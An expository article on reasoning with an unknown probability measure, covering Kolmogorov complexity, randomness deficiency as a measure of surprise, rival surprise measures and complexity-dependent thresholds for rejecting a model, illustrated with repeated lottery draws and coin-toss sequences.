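# Probabilistic reasoning with an unknown probability measure: typicality, surprise thresholds and minimum description length

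## The problem of an unknown probability measure, and the tools for it

Probability theory gives the chance of an outcome once someone has fixed a probability measure, which assigns probabilities to all the possible outcomes. Outside games of chance, people have to infer the measure from what they observe, and a strange enough observation can make them abandon the measure they used to calculate its chance. Algorithmic statistics, a branch of mathematics whose main proposals go back to the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, applies the theory of computation to this problem. Its practitioners use the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data to judge whether a proposed measure fits, when to abandon it and what to replace it with.

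### A lottery that repeats itself

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2014), in *A Computational Theory of Subjective Probability*, imagine a national lottery that draws the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for the third week in a row. Drawing six numbers out of 45 allows 8,145,060 combinations. If the draws are fair and independent, the chance of this run of three results is 1 in 8,145,060 cubed, or about 1 in 5.4 × 10^20. (The paper prints the cube itself where it means the reciprocal.) Every other run of three results has exactly the same chance, including whatever unremarkable numbers came up over the last three weeks, yet those numbers lead to no inquiry. After three weeks of 1 to 6, people would suspect unevenly weighted balls, a broken drum or an official rigging the draw, and they would no longer accept 1 in 5.4 × 10^20 as the chance of what they had seen.

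The calculation cannot represent this doubt because of how a probability measure is defined. In Kolmogorov's formulation from the 1930s, a measure on a finite list of outcomes gives each outcome a number that is zero or more, and the numbers add up to one. The probability of an event, such as "all three draws agree", is the sum over the outcomes that make it up. Conditioning on past results does not solve this. If the numbers 1 to 6 are drawn two weeks in a row, the fair-lottery measure still gives them a probability of 1 in 8,145,060 in the third week, because it treats the draws as independent. "The measure is wrong" is not one of the listed outcomes, so no sequence of results can raise the probability that the measure is wrong.

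Maguire and colleagues conclude that classical probability would never justify doubting that a die is fair, even if it rolled nothing but ones. This is correct for a single fixed measure, but it understates statistical practice, which has at least two well-developed ways of doubting a measure.

### What ordinary statistics already offers

One tool is the significance test. Before looking at the data, the statistician chooses a set of outcomes, called the critical region, whose total probability under the measure being tested is small. If the outcome falls in this region, she rejects the measure. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2000) gives examples for a fair coin with sides labelled 0 and 1. A test might reject fairness if the first ten tosses all come up 0, which happens with probability 1/1024 when the coin is fair. Another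 might reject it if the share of ones is too far from a half.

Each test detects only one kind of oddity. The sequence 0101...01 has exactly the right share of ones, so it passes the frequency test. Yet Vereshchagin and Vitányi point out in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that it is virtually impossible that independent flips of a coin of any bias produced it. A statistician could devise a test for alternation after seeing the sequence, but she could also devise a tiny critical region around any other outcome after seeing it, including last month's unremarkable lottery numbers. The region "1 to 6 every week" seems legitimate because it is so simple that someone could easily have named it in advance. Ordinary theory has no general measure of that simplicity. In *Algorithmic statistics*, Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) ask why some strings of coin tosses look plausible and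 others do not when all have the same probability, and they find no clear answer in classical probability theory.

The other standard method is Bayesian. The statistician lists the hypotheses H, gives each a prior probability P(H), and after seeing data D applies Bayes's rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) · P(H) / P(D).

This handles the lottery well. Suppose she starts by giving a one-in-a-billion chance that someone has rigged the machine to produce 1 to 6 every week. The observed run is certain if the machine is rigged this way and 5.4 × 10^20 times less likely if it is fair. After three weeks, the odds on rigging have gone from one in a billion to roughly 540 billion to one. She needs no new theory as long as her list of hypotheses includes the right alternative.

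A hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero, so the data can never support the right alternative if the prior leaves it out. Adding every alternative does not help if they all get equal weight. Suppose that for each of the 5.4 × 10^20 possible runs, the statistician adds the hypothesis that someone rigged the machine to produce exactly that run, and divides the one-in-a-billion suspicion equally among them. Whatever run appears, the data multiply the odds on its own rigging hypothesis by 5.4 × 10^20, which exactly cancels the division. The odds on rigging therefore stay at one in a billion, for 1 to 6 as much as for any other result. A prior over all the alternatives can single out strange results only if it favours some runs over others, so the statistician has to decide which runs to favour. Vitányi and Li acknowledge that in general we do not know the prior probabilities.

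Algorithmic statistics tries to fill this gap. In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács, Tromp and Vitányi (2001) describe the general task as recovering an unknown probability distribution from a single outcome x of the experiment it governs. They look for a distribution that has a "simple" description and for which x is a "typical" outcome, and most of the theory consists of defining those two words precisely. Vereshchagin and Shen imagine a device that we know nothing about and cannot run again, and they immediately add that this is oversimplified. Usually we know something about the source, often we can repeat the experiment, and someone following oil prices cares more about predicting next month's price than about modelling last year's prices.

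### Codes and code lengths

Coding theory gives "simple" an exact meaning. A code replaces each outcome with a string of bits. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends without separators. For example, Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, assigns the symbols A, B, C and D the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. The stream 0111010110 splits in only one way, into 0, 111, 0, 10 and 110, which decodes to ADABC.

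Short codewords are scarce, and the Kraft inequality fixes how scarce. A prefix code with codewords of lengths l₁, l₂, l₃ and so on exists if and only if

2^−l₁ + 2^−l₂ + 2^−l₃ + ... ≤ 1.

In the example the lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. This is the maximum the inequality allows, so adding a fifth symbol would require lengthening one of the existing codewords. To prove the inequality, note that the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion starts with a given codeword of length l fill an interval of length 2^−l. If no codeword begins another, these intervals cannot overlap, so their total length is at most 1.

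One can therefore convert between code lengths and probabilities. Given a model p (a computable probability measure proposed as the source of the data), the code with the shortest average length gives an outcome x a codeword of −log p(x) bits, up to rounding, with logarithms to base 2. Bédard illustrates this with a race between eight horses. The first four have chances of winning of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the other four have a chance of 1/64 each. The codewords for the first four have 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, and those for the other four have 6 bits each. Reporting the winner takes 2 bits on average, compared with 3 for a code with codewords of equal length.

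For the fair lottery, −log p(x) is about 23 bits per draw and 69 bits for three draws, whatever the numbers are. The model's own code therefore gives a striking result the same length as any other. A person could describe three draws of the numbers one to six much more briefly, as "one to six, three times".

### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity makes this kind of description precise. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x and then halts. "Self-delimiting" means that the end of the program can be determined from the program itself, so the programs form a prefix code. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A loop can print it, and apart from a fixed overhead the program only has to contain the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. The first n binary digits of π look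 irregular, but the program for them is nearly as short, since fixed code can compute them from n.

Most strings can't be compressed much, as a count shows. There are fewer than 2^m strings of fewer than m bits, so fewer than 2^m objects can have descriptions that short. Among all strings of length n, then, a fraction smaller than 2^−k has complexity below n − k. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. So a long series of fair coin tosses will almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself.

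The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also receives y. *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov 1968, the English printing of his 1965 paper) gives the example of a table of random decimal digits in which each digit is replaced with the last digit of its square. A very short program can produce the new table from the original. Recovering the original from the new table takes more information, because 2 and 8 both become 4, and three other pairs of digits also merge. Only 0 and 5 can be recovered from the new table alone. The other digits, about eight in ten, need one extra bit each, so a table of n digits needs about 0.8n bits.

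The complexity of x depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi explain this result, the invariance theorem, with LISP and Java. Putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of any Java program produces a LISP program that prints the same output, so complexity measured in LISP exceeds complexity measured in Java by at most the length of the compiler. The same argument works in reverse and for any other pair of general-purpose languages. The constant depends on the two languages but not on x, and mathematicians write it as O(1), meaning that it stays bounded however long x becomes.

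This is reassuring for long data but a serious weakness for short data, as the lottery shows. The Python command print([1,2,3,4,5,6]*3) has 22 characters, or 176 bits at eight bits each, far more than the 69 bits of the plain lottery code. By this measure, the run has no short description. After a hundred weeks of the same numbers, the plain code needs about 2,300 bits, while the command is only two characters longer. Kolmogorov guessed that reasonable choices of language would agree to within hundreds of bits, which is precise enough for the text of *War and Peace* (his own example) but useless for three lottery draws. Grünwald and Vitányi accordingly call the theory inherently asymptotic and warn that assigning an exact complexity to a single string means little.

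### Random programs, and why nobody can compute K

There is a second route to the same quantity, and it supplies the unequal prior that the lottery called for. Feed a universal computer with coin tosses, one bit whenever it asks for another, and let m(x) be the probability that it prints x and halts. A particular program of length l comes up with probability 2^−l, so m(x) is the sum of 2^−l over all the programs that print x. If x had just two programs, of 3 and 5 bits, m(x) would be 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32. This is the universal a priori probability. By the Kraft inequality its values over all x add up to at most 1. (They add up to less, because some programs never halt.)

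In the example K(x) is 3 and −log m(x) is about 2.7, and the closeness is no accident. The coding theorem states that

K(x) = −log m(x) + O(1).

A string with many long programs must therefore also have a short one. Bédard gives a constructive proof, in which an algorithm runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total of the probability each string has collected. Each time a string's total passes a new power of two, 2^−i, the algorithm reserves a codeword of i + 1 bits for that string. The Kraft inequality guarantees enough room for all these codewords. The shortest codeword reserved for x, together with a fixed program that rebuilds the table, is a program for x of about −log m(x) bits.

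Vitányi and Li stress another property of m, its dominance. For every computable measure p, there is a constant c such that c · m(x) is at least p(x) for all x. So if the true source is computable, m gives each outcome at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. This means m can serve as a prior when there is no list of hypotheses to assign prior probabilities to. However, the fraction may be very small if p is complicated.

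But no program can compute K. The proof adapts Berry's paradox, about "the smallest number that cannot be described in under twenty words", to programs. Suppose a program could compute K. One could then write another that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each and prints the first whose complexity exceeds some bound B. This second program consists of a fixed part plus the number B, which takes about 2 log B bits to write in self-delimiting form. If the fixed part has 1,000 bits and B is 2,000, the program is about 1,023 bits long. It would print a string that, by construction, no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

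One can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and keeping the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length eventually reaches K(x), but one never knows when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and in general there is no way to tell whether it will halt. Grünwald and Vitányi quote Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover on this problem: "You know, but you do not know you know". In practice, people use the output size of an ordinary compressor such as gzip instead. A short output proves that x has regularities, but a long one doesn't prove that x has none, since the compressor may have missed them.

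### How the programme developed

Three people came up with the idea within a few years. The first was Ray Solomonoff, an American who worked for a small research company. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, recount that in his report of November 1960 he was trying to find a prior for Bayes's rule that would work for any prediction problem, and that complexity was only a by-product. Few people noticed, and the style probably did not help. Solomonoff (1964) concedes in the abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* that "Few rigorous results are presented". In his early version, some sums also came out larger than one, a problem that later work removed by using self-delimiting programs. Kolmogorov, who came to complexity from information theory and the problem of randomness, published his definition in 1965 and later acknowledged Solomonoff's priority.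 Gregory Chaitin had the same idea independently in 1966.

Kolmogorov's 1965 paper closes with a remark about a new basis for probability theory. If a short program can specify a very large set of N elements, then almost all of its elements have complexity close to log N, and these should be regarded as its "random" members. In 1974 he proposed judging data by the smallest set containing them that a program of a given length can describe. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) reproduces the short abstract of his talk to the Moscow Mathematical Society on 16 April 1974. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2004), a survey by Grünwald and Vitányi, this abstract is the only thing he wrote on the subject. He also spoke about it at a conference in Tallinn, but accounts disagree about whether this was in 1973 or 1974 and about what he defined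 there.

Meanwhile, statisticians were working on a more practical version. Chris Wallace and David Boulton suggested in 1968 that the best way to sort things into classes is the one that allows the shortest record of all their measurements. Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length principle in 1978 and credited Solomonoff as his inspiration. Vitányi and Li connected the two lines of work in 2000. They started from Bayes's rule, replaced the unknown prior with m, and worked out the conditions under which the most probable hypothesis also gives the shortest description. In 2001, Gács and colleagues developed a systematic theory of the relation between a single set of data and a single model.

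Maguire and colleagues cited these last two papers in 2014 for the statement that probability theory now extends to cases with an "uncertain probability measure function". They were interested in a psychological question, whether people respond to compressibility when they judge likelihood. "Extends" is generous, because the algorithmic work leaves the axioms of probability unchanged and adds rules for choosing and replacing the measure to which they apply.

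Together, the rules give a procedure that starts with a model p. When an outcome x arrives, we consider its randomness deficiency, which is its code length under p, −log p(x), minus K(x|p), the length of its shortest description given p. If the deficiency is at most a chosen surprise threshold α, x counts as typical and we keep using p. If it is larger, we either collect more data, in case the pattern was a fluke, or look for a better model. We prefer the model that gives the shortest two-part description (first the model, then the data in the model's code), and check that the data are typical of it. We then predict with the new model, or with a weighted mixture of many models, until the next surprise. Since K is uncomputable, applying the procedure to real data requires replacing K with a computable code length.

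## Measuring how surprising an outcome is under a model

In 2009 the Bulgarian National Lottery drew the same six numbers twice in a row. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019) recount in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* that officials insisted nobody could have manipulated the draws, and that a commission investigated anyway. The repetition would have been strange whichever numbers came up. In a lottery with 45 numbers, a code based on the fair model uses 46 bits to describe two draws. A person could instead describe the first draw in 23 bits and add "same again" using a few more bits.

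### Randomness deficiency and typicality

Randomness deficiency measures the gap between these two lengths. For an outcome x and a model p,

d(x|p) = −log p(x) − K(x|p).

The shortest program for x receives the model p as input, so regularities that p already describes do not add to the deficiency. If a coin lands on 1 in 99% of tosses under the model, a hundred ones in a row have a very short description, but the model's code also uses only about 1.5 bits for them, so the deficiency is close to zero. The deficiency can never fall far below zero, because a program can print x by decoding its codeword under p, and such a program needs only −log p(x) bits plus a fixed-length decoder.

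In 2014 Maguire and colleagues used this quantity to define typicality. They call x typical of p at surprise threshold α if

K(x|p*) ≥ −log p(x) − α,

where p* is the shortest program for p. Rearranged, the condition says that the deficiency is at most α, whose size depends partly on how many false alarms one can tolerate. Supplying p* instead of p makes a small difference, because a machine can compute p from p* but not, in general, p* from p. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, put the effect of such a substitution at a constant in many cases and at worst a logarithmic term.

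Low probability alone cannot measure surprise, since all results of a fair lottery are equally improbable. Looking for outcomes that are less probable than the rest does not help either. If a model spreads half its probability over a vast number of outcomes that are each extremely unlikely, half of all observations will be among those outcomes.

Even the most probable outcome can be surprising. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a reading of exactly zero from a bell curve centred on zero. If the standard deviation is 1 and the instrument records twelve decimal places, 0.000000000000 is the most likely reading, with a probability of about 4 in 10^13. The model's code uses 41 bits for zero and for other readings very near the centre, but zero has a far shorter description than the others, so an engineer who saw it would be right to check whether the sensor was still connected.

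### Why large deficiencies are rare

If p really is the source of the data, large deficiencies almost never occur. Vereshchagin and Shen prove this in two steps. The first is to find the average of 2^d(x|p) when p generates x. Each outcome contributes its probability multiplied by its score, and since 2^(−log p(x)) is... simply 1/p(x), the score is 2^(−K(x|p)) / p(x). The probability cancels:

Σ p(x) · 2^(−K(x|p)) / p(x) = Σ 2^(−K(x|p)) ≤ 1,

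where the sums run over all outcomes with positive probability. The last inequality is the Kraft inequality, which applies because the shortest programs for the different outcomes form a prefix code. Vereshchagin and Shen write the proof with the universal a priori probability, conditional on p, in place of 2^(−K(x|p)). The coding theorem makes the two equal up to a constant factor.

The second step is Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and averages at most 1, the probability that it reaches t is at most 1/t, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. Setting t = 2^c gives

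probability that d(x|p) ≥ c is at most 2^−c.

Under the model, the probability of a deficiency of 10 bits or more is therefore at most 1 in 1,024, and the probability of 20 bits or more is at most about one in a million. This bound is useful because it holds for every computable model, though for fair coin tosses it adds little to the counting argument about compressible strings.

The result also has a betting interpretation. Suppose a ticket costs one euro and pays 2^d(x|p) euros. If p is the true source, the average payout is at most one euro, so a large payout is evidence against p. Statisticians call such a payout an e-value, and Ebtekar and colleagues present randomness deficiency as a universal test of this type.

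### Why no other test detects much more

"Universal" refers to a second theorem, which compares randomness deficiency with every rival test in a broad class. A rival gives each outcome a score t(x|p), in bits, such that 2^t(x|p) also averages at most 1 under every p. It must also be lower semicomputable, meaning that some program can approximate the score from below, raising its estimate step by step, even if nobody can tell when it has reached the final value. Randomness deficiency qualifies because one can approximate K from above. The theorem says that for each rival there is a constant c such that

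t(x|p) ≤ d(x|p) + c

for all outcomes and all models.

The proof turns the rival test into a code by defining q(x) = p(x) · 2^t(x|p). The scores 2^t(x|p) average at most 1 under p, so the values of q add up to at most 1 and q can serve as a set of probabilities. If q is lower semicomputable, the universal a priori probability dominates it, and by the coding theorem x has a program of at most −log q(x) + c bits, which equals −log p(x) − t(x|p) + c. So if the test gives 50 bits of evidence against the model, x has a description about 50 bits shorter than −log p(x), and its deficiency is at least about 50 bits.

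The constant is roughly the length of the program for the test, which solves the problem of tests invented after seeing the result. For any run of three lottery draws, there is a test that scores only that run, at 69 bits, and is allowed because its average is exactly 1. But if the numbers are irregular, the program has to contain them, which takes about 69 bits and cancels the whole score. For "1 to 6 every week", the program is much shorter once the run is long enough to outweigh the fixed overhead. A simple critical region therefore counts even if nobody announced it beforehand.

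The definition of randomness deficiency has several versions. *Relations between randomness deficiencies* (2016) credits the first deficiency function to the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf. He used a nested series of sets, the nth of which has a probability of at most 2^−n, and scored an outcome by the number of the last set that contains it. This limits the probability of a high score directly, without limiting the average score. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) compares the two approaches and finds that they assign infinite deficiency to the same infinite sequences. For a string x of n coin tosses, Kolmogorov first suggested n minus the plain complexity of x, which does not require programs to be self-delimiting. Vereshchagin and Shen report that this differs from their own version by at most a term logarithmic in the deficiency. Péter Gács's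 *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) start with a universal test for arbitrary measures and define the deficiency as its logarithm.

### Thirty coin tosses

The 2019 paper by Maguire and colleagues illustrates the idea with two results of tossing a coin thirty times:

100100010011010011011111111100

000000000000000000000000000000

Under the fair-coin model, each sequence of 30 flips takes 30 bits. The paper gives the sequence of thirty zeros a description of length 18 and compares this with the 30 bits. But 18 is the number of characters in the phrase "Print thirty zeros". With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, each character takes about 4.75 bits, so the phrase takes about 86 bits, nearly three times as many as the sequence it describes.

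A fair comparison needs a binary code fixed before the tosses. In one simple code, if the first bit is 0, the thirty tosses follow. If the first bit is 1, the rest describes a block that repeats until it fills thirty places. It gives the block's length k as k − 1 ones and a zero, then the k bits of the block itself. The all-zeros sequence has a block of length one, so it takes 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 bits. The alternating sequence 0101...01 takes 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 bits. The irregular sequence takes 31 bits, one more than under the model's code. The codewords satisfy the Kraft inequality because those starting with 0 contribute 1/2 to the Kraft sum and those starting with 1 contribute slightly less than 1/2.

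The zeros thus save 27 bits. The proof above works for any prefix code, so a fair coin produces a saving of 27 bits or more with a probability of at most 2^−27, or one in 134 million. (The true figure is one in 537 million, because only thirty zeros and thirty ones save that much.)

To turn this saving into a statement about K, we have to add the length of a program that decodes the scheme, and that length depends on the programming language. As Vereshchagin and Shen note, knowing the fair-coin model for n tosses amounts to knowing n. The program for n zeros therefore has some constant length c, and the deficiency is n − c. For thirty zeros, as for three lottery draws, c can exceed the whole saving.

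The irregular sequence does have some pattern, since it contains nine ones in a row. Only about one sequence in 45 contains a run of at least nine ones, so a code for just those sequences would save 5.5 bits. But the code would also have to specify that the pattern is a run, that it consists of ones and that its length is nine, which would use up most or all of the saving.

Maguire and colleagues divide the deficiency by the code length under the model, which gives surprise per bit of observation on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes outcomes of different lengths comparable, but it discards the probability bound. A deficiency of 27 bits out of 30 and one of 2,700 out of 3,000 both give 0.9, although the bounds on their probabilities are 2^−27 and 2^−2,700.

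### When disorder is the surprise

The surprising outcomes so far have been orderly, but an outcome can also be surprising because it breaks a pattern. Someone who has seen 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 will be more surprised if the next number is 86 than if it is 8. The 2019 paper argues that deficiency covers this case too, because the 86 rules out the ascending sequence as an explanation and leaves the pattern in the first seven numbers unexplained.

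The argument is sound, but the paper's figures are not. The paper gives the ascending sequence of length n a probability of order 1/n² and every other sequence of that length a probability of order 2^−n. These cannot be probabilities, because they add up to far more than 1. Even if the numbers only go up to 100, there are 10^16 sequences of length eight, and at 2^−8 each their total would be about 39 trillion. The 2^−n figure also gives the wrong answer for the paper's own example. At n = 8 the model's code would use 8 bits for the sequence, and naming the number 86 alone takes nearly 7 bits, so hardly any deficiency would remain.

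A small change repairs the example. Suppose the model gives the sequence from 1 to 8 a probability of one half, and otherwise draws eight numbers at random from 1 to 100. The model's code then uses 1 bit for that sequence and 54 bits for the one that ends in 86. A program for the second sequence needs nearly 7 bits to specify 86, plus a fixed number of bits to print 1 to 7 first. The deficiency is about 47 bits, less a constant. Eight irregular numbers also take 54 bits under this model, but their shortest description is about as long, so they are typical.

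An irregular outcome is surprising when the model gives such outcomes a low total probability. If the model gives the random draws a total probability of one in a million, its code uses about 73 bits for eight irregular numbers. Listing the numbers directly takes 53 bits, so the deficiency is about 20 bits.

Ebtekar and colleagues derive a general formula for biased coins. Suppose a coin should land on 1 in a tenth of tosses, but 1,000 tosses give 500 ones in no particular order. The shortest description of this result has about 1,000 bits, compared with about 469 for a typical result. The code length under the model rises even more, to 1,737 bits, which leaves a deficiency of about 737 bits. The formula shows that unusually incompressible data are also deficient under such a model, so a theory based on short descriptions is consistent with the practice of some software, which flags data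 as anomalous when they compress unusually badly.

### Three other measures of surprise

The oldest alternative is the code length −log p(x), or surprisal. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* describes it as a very common measure of unpredictability in research on music and speech. It needs only one model and is easy to compute. It often works well for events such as the next note of a melody, because the alternatives have different probabilities, but it does not distinguish between equally probable outcomes. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, notes that the "white snow" on an untuned television carries more Shannon information than any programme but bores viewers after a few seconds.

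Baldi's alternative measures how far the data change the observer's beliefs. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior and posterior probabilities of the observer's models, which is an average of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Baldi averaged over the prior, while Itti and Baldi averaged over the posterior in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*. They called the unit of surprise a "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of a model's probability. They recorded where eight people looked while watching video clips and found that 72% of eye movements went to places with above-average surprise.

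For the coin, suppose the observer considers every bias from 0 to 1 and starts with a uniform prior. By Itti and Baldi's definition, thirty zeros then carry 3.6 bits of surprise, and the irregular sequence, which has 17 ones, carries 1.5. The alternating sequence also carries 1.5 bits. Its regularity adds no surprise because every model in the class treats the tosses as independent, so only the number of ones affects the posterior. The observer could add models that allow for alternation, but would have to think of them first.

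Baldi acknowledged in 2002 that surprise is low once the data stop changing the observer's beliefs, even if the whole class of models is wrong. Maguire and colleagues make this their main objection. They argue that a brick coming through the window is surprising precisely because nobody had a hypothesis about bricks. They also point out that a dog-shaped cloud attracts attention although, on reflection, it changes no one's beliefs about clouds.

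The French cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles proposed a third measure, unexpectedness, which is generation complexity minus description complexity. Generation complexity is the length of the simplest causal story that, as far as the observer knows, could have produced the situation. Description complexity is the length of the shortest description the observer can find. Dessalles's website, SimplicityTheory, gives the example of a child in a car who notices that a display reads 66666. Producing five digits takes five choices among ten, or 16.6 bits, while describing them takes one digit and an instruction to copy it. If we ignore the copy instruction, the description takes 3.3 bits and the unexpectedness is 13.3 bits, which Dessalles converts into a subjective probability of 2^−13.3, or about 1 in 10,000.

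For a fair lottery or a fair coin, this is nearly the same calculation as randomness deficiency, and Saillenfest and Dessalles, in *Some Probability Judgments may Rely on Complexity Assessments*, treat deficiency as a special case. One difference is that simplicity depends on what the observer knows. A lottery draw that matches your telephone number is simple only for you. Another is that generation complexity takes account of causes other than chance. In *Simplicity Theory and Probability*, Dessalles (2008) gives the example of a wood with evenly spaced trees, which is unsurprising where people plant trees but surprising on an island that has long been uninhabited. Sileno and Dessalles (2023), in *Three Conjectures on Unexpectedeness*, therefore compute generation complexity on a machine that represents the world and description complexity on a separate one that represents the mind.

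Because of this flexibility, the proof that large deficiencies are rare does not apply to Dessalles's definition. The proof requires the first term to be the code length under p and the second to come from a prefix code, and the definition guarantees neither. In the shortcut with 66666, ten of the 100,000 possible readings repeat a single digit, so 1 in 10,000 is the right probability for that pattern. But the child would also have pointed out 12345 or 12321. The calculation leaves out the bits that specify the kind of pattern, which would correct for all the other patterns that would have seemed just as striking. Saillenfest and Dessalles note that 2^−U, where U is the unexpectedness, is not a probability measure. Two irregular lottery draws each have an unexpectedness of about zero, so their values of 2^−U already add up to about 2.

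The table compares the measures on three sequences of thirty tosses. All figures are in bits, and those for unexpectedness exclude the bits needed for copying.

| Measure | Needed in advance | Thirty zeros | 0101...01 | Irregular sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | One model | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Saving with the repeating-block code | One model and a code for patterns | 27 | 25 | −1 |
| Bayesian surprise, averaged over the posterior | A class of models and a prior | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
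| Bayesian surprise, averaged over the prior | A class of models and a prior | 38.3 | 11.1 | 11.5 |
| Unexpectedness | A causal story and the observer's concepts | 29 | 28 | 0 |

Randomness deficiency itself would use the shortest program instead of the hand-made code for patterns, but it cannot be computed and involves an unknown constant.

Maguire and colleagues concede that their approach and the Bayesian one are theoretically equivalent "at the limit", but say that theirs is more convenient when there is no clear list of hypotheses. They do not derive the equivalence, but the coding theorem indicates how far it holds. By this theorem, 2^d(x|p) equals m(x|p)/p(x) up to a constant factor, where d(x|p) is the randomness deficiency of x and m(x|p) is its universal a priori probability given the model. This ratio is the factor by which Bayes's rule multiplies the odds on m against p. Randomness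 deficiency is therefore the weight of evidence against p when the alternative is a mixture of all computable sources that favours the simple ones.

The same outcomes then count against p under both accounts, but the amount of surprise differs. Suppose an observer gives the mixture a prior probability of 1 in 1,024 and p the rest. An outcome with a deficiency of 27 bits makes her almost certain that p is wrong, and her Bayesian surprise is about 10 bits, the logarithm of 1,024. A deficiency of 2,900 bits would also give about 10 bits, because her beliefs can barely change further once she is almost certain.

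## Setting the surprise threshold

A surprise threshold, α, sets how large a deficiency, in bits, must be for an observation to count as surprising. Maguire and colleagues require only that α be positive and give no rule for choosing it. Statisticians and physicists have needed a similar number for three centuries, and they first used a cut-off on probability itself.

### Why improbable events cannot all be impossible

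Jacob Bernoulli, whose book on probability appeared in 1713, proposed treating very improbable events as "morally impossible". He wanted magistrates to set the threshold, for example at 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, as Gurevich and Passmore (2011) recount in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*. In 1833 the French scholar Augustin Cournot remarked that people treat odds of 1,000 to 1 as almost certain, but would hardly treat odds of 12 to 1 that way, according to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026). Cournot was apparently also the first to say, later, that probability theory gains empirical meaning only by declaring events of vanishingly small probability impossible, according to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018). This rule is now called Cournot's principle, and Émile Borel called it the single law of chance.

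Taken literally, the rule contradicts itself. *Algorithmic Information Theory – A Consistent Approach to Randomness and Hypothesis Testing* (Kreinovich, Kosheleva and Le, 2025) considers N tosses of a fair coin. Every sequence has probability 2^−N. When 2^−N is below the cut-off, under the rule none of them can occur, yet N tosses always produce one. With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, this happens at ten tosses. Particle physicists use a much stricter cut-off, "five sigma", which the paper puts at about 6 in 10 million, but the same contradiction appears at 21 tosses.

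Kreinovich (2009), in *Toward Formalizing Non-Monotonic Reasoning in Physics*, connects this with Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. Nobody should expect to win a big lottery, because for each ticket the statement "this ticket will lose" is nearly certain. It does not follow that all these statements are true, since somebody wins. *Generalization of the Born rule* (2008) therefore limits the principle to a given event in a single trial.

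The usual way to pick the event is to name it beforehand. If someone writes down one sequence of ten tosses and a fair coin would produce it with probability 1 in 1,024, then seeing that sequence is a reason for surprise. Gurevich and Passmore require only that the specification be independent of the outcome, and a simple enough specification can meet that condition even if it is made after the tosses.

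### A cut-off that depends on the description

Kreinovich attributes to Kolmogorov the idea of making the cut-off itself depend on the complexity of the event. In the version of Kreinovich and colleagues, an event E counts against the hypothesis if

p(E) ≤ p₀ · 2^(−a·K(E)),

where p₀ is a small number and a is slightly larger than 1. Take 100 tosses and p₀ = 1/1,024, and suppose that "all heads" has a description of 20 bits. With a close to 1, the cut-off for this event is about 2^−30. Its probability is 2^−100, so the fair-coin hypothesis goes. An irregular sequence has the same probability but needs about 100 bits, which lowers its cut-off to 2^−110, and the hypothesis survives.

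This rule is consistent because the events it forbids have a small total probability. At most 2^n events have descriptions of n bits, and each forbidden one among them has a probability of at most p₀ · 2^(−a·n), so together they contribute at most p₀ · 2^(−(a−1)·n). Summing this geometric series over all n gives p₀/(2^(a−1) − 1), which is about 12.6 times p₀ for a = 1.11. If the descriptions are self-delimiting, the Kraft inequality guarantees that the numbers 2^−K(E) add up to at most 1, so one can set a = 1 and the forbidden events have a total probability of at most p₀.

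If a = 1, p₀ = 2^−α and the event is a single outcome x, the condition becomes −log p(x) − K(x) ≥ α. This is the surprise threshold again, except that the program does not receive the model as input.

Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, compare the rule to the Bonferroni correction, in which a statistician who has run k tests multiplies the smallest p-value by k. An event of complexity 100 belongs to a family of about 2^100 events that are at least as simple, so the rule multiplies its probability by 2^100. If that event has probability 2^−1000, its corrected probability is 2^−900. An event of complexity 1,000 and probability 2^−2000 has a corrected probability of 2^−1000, so it is stronger evidence despite being far more complex.

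You can reject a hypothesis this way without knowing the exact value of K. As Kreinovich and colleagues point out, any known description is at least as long as the shortest one. If the event is improbable enough to reject the hypothesis using the longer description, it is also improbable enough using the shortest, so an observer with a poor compressor will miss patterns but will not raise extra false alarms.

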